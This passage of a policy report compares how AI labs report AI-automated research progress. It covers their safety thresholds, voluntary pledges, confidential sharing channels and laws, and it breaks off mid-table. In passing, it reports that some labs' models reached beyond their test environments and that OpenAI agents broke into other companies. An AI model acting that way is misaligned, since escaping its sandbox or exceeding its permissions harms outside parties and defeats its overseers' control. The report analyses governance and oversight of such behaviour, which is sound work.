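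Anthropic made its reporting requirements stricter as it made its precautions less binding. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If it finds that an internal model poses much greater risks of those kinds than any it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets, but since July it has had to say when it does so. The July revision also narrowed internal access to the fully unredacted report, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

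This suggests that Anthropic considers reporting much less burdensome than holding back a model, since it promises to report regardless of what its rivals do. But it may redact trade secrets, which include much of what would make the reports useful as a source of metrics.

Outside reviewers can publicly criticize a Risk Report, including its redactions, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR could not require Anthropic to change anything.

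Anthropic has also repeatedly redefined the threshold for AI research, which it first added in 2024:

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: AI can automate entry-level research, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
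| 3.1 (April 2026) | The doubling refers to progress in overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |

Anthropic had good reasons for these changes. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean two very different things, and in July the company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz also notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions have become more specific. But Anthropic used three definitions in five months, which makes it hard to identify a trend.

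### Three companies, three thresholds

The companies' current thresholds for AI research differ in what they measure, the baseline they use and what happens when a model reaches them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Whether AI could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or whether progress has doubled because of automation | High: whether AI is like giving each researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: whether a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Whether AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could fully automate a research team's work |
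| Baseline | Progress without significant help from AI | 2024 | "Historical rates", with no year |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible officer | Company leaders, on an internal group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Security projects, monitoring of AI development and published reports | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Security and deployment precautions |

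If AI alone had raised each company's research to three times its 2024 pace, Anthropic would probably declare its threshold met. OpenAI would not have reached the pace in its Critical threshold, but it could still cross that threshold if it had an AI agent that outperformed human research scientists. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold speedup was "substantial". An official who knew only whether each company had crossed its own threshold could easily conclude that Anthropic was moving fastest.

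*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold would take effect too late. At five times the usual pace, a laboratory makes almost three years of normal progress in seven months, and OpenAI has not specified how many months count as "several" or how to measure a generation of models. The critique also notes that, in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. A shared outside test would make the companies easier to compare, but METR would need far longer tasks than it had in the spring to detect a two-month horizon.

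OpenAI is rewriting its rules, but it has concentrated on containing its models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from one of these stages to the next, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Other laboratories could measure the same response time fairly easily, but it would not show how much of their research is done by AI.

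OpenAI is also making more use of outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They could also check figures on the pace of research if OpenAI expanded their remit.

Google DeepMind revised its framework on April 17, 2026. It merged the section on AI research with the one on misalignment. It also added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated post. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin. The company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

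### When a doubling is not the same doubling

Anthropic's February threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR also estimated a doubling, but its baseline runs only from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast, so the two are not equivalent.

METR's trend lines imply that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's capability index during that period and 29 points a year afterward. If the models had followed Epoch AI's industry trend, they would have gained only about 8 points a year before April 2024.

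| Baseline | Two years of progress | Time needed at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 (8 points a year) | 16 points | 6.6 months |
| March 2024 to October 2025 (15 points a year) | 30 points | 12.4 months |

The same recent pace easily meets the threshold against the earlier baseline but narrowly misses it against the later one. The figure for the earlier baseline is only a rough estimate because it is based on the industry's progress just before the break, and progress between 2018 and 2022 may have been faster or slower.

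METR's estimate doesn't settle the question under the current wording either. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, rather than with a baseline year. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months. If Anthropic's best three generations in that period had improved at 18 points a year, doubling that rate would take 36 points a year, and 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. But if AI was already contributing significantly in 2025, Anthropic would have to use an earlier and probably slower period, and the threshold would be easier to reach.

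The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, a pace twice the baseline is only about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. At the same share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the baseline to meet this condition, because the pace without AI would then be about 1.33 times the baseline. That is within the range METR thought possible, but well above its central estimate.

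Cotra compared METR's findings with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who accepted every number in METR's report but also compared them with the expected rate could conclude that Anthropic had not crossed it.

Even the word "double" can be misread. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate would produce 81-fold progress in a year, because the ninefold improvement would happen twice. Someone who thought doubling meant 18-fold progress would declare the threshold met when the rate had risen by only about 30%.

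In July, Anthropic also ruled out a case that might interest officials, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 7 without AI, but AI kept it at 15, AI would be responsible for more than half of the company's progress. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because a constant pace does not show that progress will accelerate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it means a laboratory could depend heavily on AI for its research and truthfully report that it had not crossed the threshold.

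### What Anthropic concluded

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of a securities filing by Anthropic. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened in the past. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

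The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting a doubling. Zinner adds that METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

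Allowing forecasts is sensible because benchmark trends appear only after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than past results. Zinner writes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when, and that the evidence METR could not publish included forecasts of future models' metrics. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned from a document written for investors that the company had met one of its most important safety thresholds.

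Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests of its models, and comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside researchers it rewards for doing so. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current.

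Version 3.4 requires at least one outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic based its determination on future models and has not judged that any current model crosses it. Read literally, the policy may therefore not require an outside review yet, although Anthropic let METR review the relevant section of its August report. The company could remove the ambiguity by applying the requirement to every report published after a determination, whatever its basis.

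### Are frameworks a good model for sharing metrics?

The best argument for RAND's analogy is that safety frameworks spread widely without a law requiring them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy that September. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, that it drew on METR's proposal.

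Imitation also led the companies to discuss capability thresholds, safeguards and safety cases in similar terms, and three competitors independently track the automation of AI research as a danger. If one company began publishing a quarterly automation figure in a clear format, others might copy that too. Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for regulation. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to address California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act.

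However, a framework reveals very little to competitors. A company can publish its thresholds without disclosing how close it is to them, whereas a development metric may show which methods work. The spread of frameworks is good evidence that companies will follow each other in disclosing information of little use to competitors, but weaker evidence that they will do the same with development metrics.

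Companies can also change their frameworks when competition intensifies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also made its strongest precautions depend on what other companies do. A company could similarly weaken a commitment to publish metrics if a competitor stopped publishing.

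Two of Anthropic's commitments could make competition safer. If it has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will at least match their precautions, delaying development if necessary. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition is met. OpenAI's exception for lowering its standards, by contrast, depends on a rival's public release, which anyone can see. Without shared metrics, companies will find it easier to justify lowering their standards than to show that they should raise them.

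Metrics could make the existing frameworks more useful, even though the frameworks don't supply a common way to measure. At present, a company can report only whether it is above or below its own threshold. METR made a similar complaint about Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". Companies could publish the estimate itself, with its range and baseline, each time they assess a threshold. A company that changed its definition could report the figure under both the old and new definitions for a year, so that readers could tell whether its research had changed or only the measurement.

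## How well companies have kept joint voluntary commitments

Each company writes its own safety framework and can change it. A joint pledge looks like a better route to a common baseline because several companies make the same promises at once, usually to a government. The main examples are two sets of commitments from 2023 and 2024, which researchers have had time to check, and two agreements from autumn 2026, which are still very new.

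### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple did so in July 2024. They agreed to attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming), protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

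In the other two commitments, companies agreed to publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations, and to work toward telling governments and one another about dangerous or emergent capabilities. The second commitment included joining a forum that could share news of advances at the frontier. The forum is the closest thing in the text to sharing development metrics, but no company promised to report a particular figure about its own research.

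At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group overlapped with the White House signatories but also included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and way of measuring.

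### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared what all sixteen White House signatories had promised with what they had published by the end of 2024. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random, with the same overall share of yeses, would have agreed about half the time.

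The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
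| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on major social problems | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The lowest average is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which they list as scoring zero in one place and give full marks in another. With sixteen companies, that change in one company's score moves the average by about six points. The overall average rounds to 53% with either figure.

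Companies did much better on some parts of the information-sharing score than on others. All sixteen belonged to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. All sixteen publicly described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations.

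The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, in which case the pledge partly described what those companies were doing anyway. Such a study can't show how they would have behaved without signing.

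### What a score of zero can hide

A zero in the study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The company may have kept the promise without telling anyone, and only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. This limitation matters most for security, where describing defenses in detail could help a thief. If half of the companies had a program to detect insider threats, but only a quarter of those described it in public, the study would find a rate of 12.5% instead of 50%.

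Scores can also be too high, because a company can earn a point by describing a program that does very little. Wang and colleagues deliberately set a low bar where a commitment's wording was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws without specifying that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic took a better approach by publishing a page that listed each commitment next to the actions it had taken, although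 it was still judging its own compliance.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, argues for outside auditors with access to confidential material, because public transparency can't be enough when many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that could withstand deception. It also concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. METR's inspection of Anthropic later that year drew on such information.

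A promise to publish a metric would be much easier to score than most of the White House commitments, because a company that did not publish it would have broken the promise, whatever it was doing in private.

### Frameworks since Seoul, and a falling index

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, so the simplest check is to count them. Only three frontier companies had a framework at the time of the summit, and METR later compared the frameworks of twelve companies. If METR missed none, at most three quarters of the original sixteen signatories have kept their promise. That is a respectable result for a pledge without penalties, though the signatories also had legal reasons to write frameworks once California and the EU began to require them.

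The promise to hold back dangerous models is harder to check. It has probably weakened, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. These changes don't necessarily break the Seoul commitments, because companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Counting how many companies have safety frameworks would miss such changes.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a broader, annual measure of openness. It scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, including about the data and compute behind their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but said less about their methods, the role of outsiders, and whether test questions had appeared in the training data.

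The average can fall because companies disclose less, because the index adds companies that are more secretive, or because the questions get harder, so the 18-point drop doesn't show that any particular company became less open. It is still evidence against the idea that annual public scoring will steadily increase disclosure across the industry.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This resembles unravelling that stops partway. The index and the White House study are not fully independent evidence, because Kevin Klyman worked on both and Wang and colleagues based their method on the index's first edition.

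### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

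1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

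*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the wording on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The two-page text creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

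To comply with the first layer, a company has to measure its models during training, so it may well collect something close to development metrics. But in all four layers, the reports go no further than the board. The companies did not agree to publish any figures, and they could limit their regular meetings to general advice.

The external auditor is the most promising part, but each company picks its own, and the audit covers whether the controls work rather than how fast research is moving. The quoted wording doesn't specify how long an audit lasts or how much the auditor sees, so a two-week review and a year of embedded access might both qualify. Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outside evaluators, so the third layer adds little to their obligations. It would probably change more at xAI or Nvidia. Nvidia took on the same duties as the others, although it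 is mainly a chipmaker. Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for treating very different companies alike.

There is little public evidence so far of what the Accord has changed. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and this board could eventually provide the outside check that the Accord's text lacks. The most concrete work on standards has been OpenAI's post on pretraining loss, which Altman linked to the Accord, and Anthropic's reply. The two companies, out of six signatories, have begun to argue publicly about what a standard should measure but have not agreed on one.

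### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the Accord, governments and companies meeting in Paris signed a declaration on AI safety and security, known as the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organizations, and the list remained open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had all signed Trump's Accord.

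OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed all four pledges. They also had the two highest scores in the White House study.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 (first sixteen) | Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 | Score in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 77% |
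| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 73% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | 67% |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | 50% |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 43% |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |

The Paris Call goes further than the earlier pledges in making results comparable. Its signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a shared public repository. Developers also committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut models down, including during training and internal use. These commitments all concern models and their safety, so a company could comply in full without revealing how much of its research AI performs.

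The language is weaker where compliance would be harder. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for warning one another about serious incidents and early signs of harm. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no deadlines, leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive, and relies on national authorities and independent evaluators without naming any. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists verification, a word missing from the Canadian version, among its urgent priorities but adds no new procedure.

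The Paris Call was less than a month old in early December, so its main promises can't be judged yet. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On November 18, OpenAI described a central system for halting a job. This fits the Call's promise on shutdown, though OpenAI may have been building the system well before the Call.

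Two other episodes are less encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic passed up an early chance to produce comparable results when they measured their losses on different texts. And on December 4 Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full METR assessment. The refusal doesn't breach the Paris Call, because the promise to publish covers only non-sensitive findings, and for now Anthropic decides which of its findings are sensitive.

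### Which promises companies keep

Whether companies keep a commitment seems to depend most on how burdensome it is. All sixteen White House signatories joined a forum and described their models' capabilities, which is easy and may attract customers. Only two shared non-public information with the government, and only two carried out red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list. The disclosure models predict this pattern.

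Precise wording helps outsiders check a promise, but the evidence that it helps companies keep one is mixed. The red-teaming list was among the more specific parts of the 2023 text, and few companies satisfied it. At least ten got the point for protecting children, which was worded so vaguely that almost any effort would qualify, so a high score can overstate a company's effort. The strongest evidence that specific wording helps is the labeling of audio and images. Most of the companies that make such material helped run a coalition with a shared technical standard, so they knew exactly what to implement.

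A deadline probably helps too, although Seoul is the only clear example among the four pledges. The companies had to publish a particular document before a particular summit, and anyone could see whether they had. The White House commitments had no deadline.

There is less evidence about whether naming a checker helps, because none of the pledges assigns the checking to a specific outside body.

| Pledge | What an outsider can check | Deadline | Outside checker |
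|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | Public reports on models | None | None |
| Seoul 2024 | A published safety framework | February 2025 | None named |
| White House Accord 2026 | Whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee | None reported | An auditor the company chooses |
| Paris Call 2026 | Evaluation results in a standard format | None | Authorities and evaluators, none named |

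Four pledges are too few to separate the effects of these features properly. The pledge to publish a framework was specific, took little effort to fulfill, and had a deadline, so any of the three could explain why so many companies fulfilled it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what evidence would be sufficient, fit the duties to each company's role, and require a public report, for example six months after signing.

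A pledge on metrics that followed this advice might require each laboratory to report, by the end of March, the share of its research tasks that AI led in the previous quarter. The laboratories would use a common scale and send their figures to METR. METR would publish a list of those that had reported, so everyone would know on April 1 which had kept the promise. It would still have to examine the underlying records to know whether the laboratories had reported honestly. Fewer companies might sign, because people would notice more easily if they broke a precise promise. The Paris Call probably attracted a varied group partly because it required so little by any fixed date.

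### Do pledges delay laws or shape them?

Critics worry that companies sign pledges to avoid laws. The Accord gives this worry some support, since Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and presented self-policing as the alternative, as in NPR's headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Suijs and Wielhouwer's model of firms under regulatory threat predicts behavior much like what the critics fear.

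The usual defense of voluntary pledges is that lawmakers can copy them. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Safety frameworks are the best example. They began as a voluntary practice and then became part of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. METR (2025) drafted a reference framework and could trace much of its content to SB 53 or the Code. Signatories to the Code must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, so one company's voluntary improvement can raise what regulators expect from the rest.

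Both accounts can be true of the same pledge. Lawmakers could require frameworks fairly easily because several companies had already shown that writing one was feasible and not very burdensome. No comparable voluntary practice exists for development metrics, so legislators who wanted to require companies to report them would have no agreed definitions to copy. A successful pledge could supply those definitions. But companies that expect their voluntary practice to become law have a reason to keep it modest, because they may later have to report every figure they volunteer now.

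## Confidential sharing through governments and industry bodies

Laboratories can share development metrics without publishing them. They already warn one another about threats, let governments test their models and report some accidents to officials. They could use the same channels to share metrics, including the four that Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommended reporting confidentially to governments, but so far they have shared very few this way.

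### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share safety information with each other. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

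The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safety tests and detecting intruders, all tied to safety or security. The Forum has also built legal and technical systems to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very little about how the exchange works is public. Outsiders can't tell how often each member contributes.

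The dangerous capabilities include "model autonomy", so a member could report that its model had completed a research project unaided. But the agreement doesn't cover the share of a company's research that AI performs, or how the company divides its compute. The restrictions on use would also do little to protect such figures. A company can do little with a jailbreak it receives except fix its own model, but if it learns that a rival has doubled its spending on reinforcement learning, it can't forget this when it sets its own budget. Nobody could prove that the information had influenced it.

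The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 paper also provides some evidence for RAND's claim that regulatory worries discourage sharing. In it, the Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It wants governments to ensure that taking part in an exchange doesn't trigger a duty to report. Here the laboratories' own association acknowledges the fear, but it also has an interest in obtaining legal protection for its members, and its paper gives no example of a company that withheld something for this reason.

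Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. A standards body could define and collect development metrics, which the Forum's agreement does not do.

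### What government testers receive

The US government tests frontier models through a small center in the Commerce Department, known for most of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

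Under the May agreements, the center can test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who had disabled its protections. Testers can also measure how well a model does research tasks, but they can't learn from the model how much of its developer's research it performs, how closely people check that work or how much compute it uses.

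The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it covered internal research.

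A laboratory that shares a sensitive figure also needs to know who will read it. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A company might reasonably trust the center's technical staff with a figure but not want the president's advisers to see it.

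IFP wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and let it place its own staff inside frontier companies. These staff would see research projects and models in internal use, so they could collect development metrics directly.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but companies give it access voluntarily. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. One government can thus easily interrupt companies' voluntary sharing with another. An international body that collected development metrics would face the same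 risk unless the governments involved had agreed in advance not to interfere.

### Legal duties in December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring confidential reports on AI research. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A company could include the share of its research that AI leads, but it could also comply with a few paragraphs that contain no figures.

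SB 53 also gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies, and that neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, so officials could learn about risky automation from an employee.

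The RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can also demand technical documentation, including how much compute a company used to train a model, which is a development metric. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in what they receive. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, under which they send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their annual sales.

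But the Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that it therefore does not cover internal testing. If they are right, the exemption could also cover a model that a company uses only to help build its successor, which is the case where development metrics matter most.

Two bills in the US Congress would go further. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, companies would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model showed that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The government would then know that a company had reached that threshold, but not how quickly its research progressed afterward. IFP supports laws on risk management and incidents, but would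 leave sharing the metrics voluntary.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What they receive | Development metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Only test results, such as those on autonomy |
| US testing agreements | Commerce Department center | Models, before and after release | None required |
| UK testing | AI Security Institute | Models, voluntarily | None required |
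| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incidents | Allowed but not required |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New York State | Incidents within 72 hours | None specific to automated research |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | Model documentation, risk reports and incidents | Training compute |

### One average from five companies

How well a confidential aggregate hides each company's figure depends on how many companies report, how large they are and how often the group changes.

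Suppose five companies each tell a trusted body what share of their research AI leads, and the body publishes only the average, weighted by the number of researchers at each company.

| Company | Share of the five companies' researchers | Research led by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
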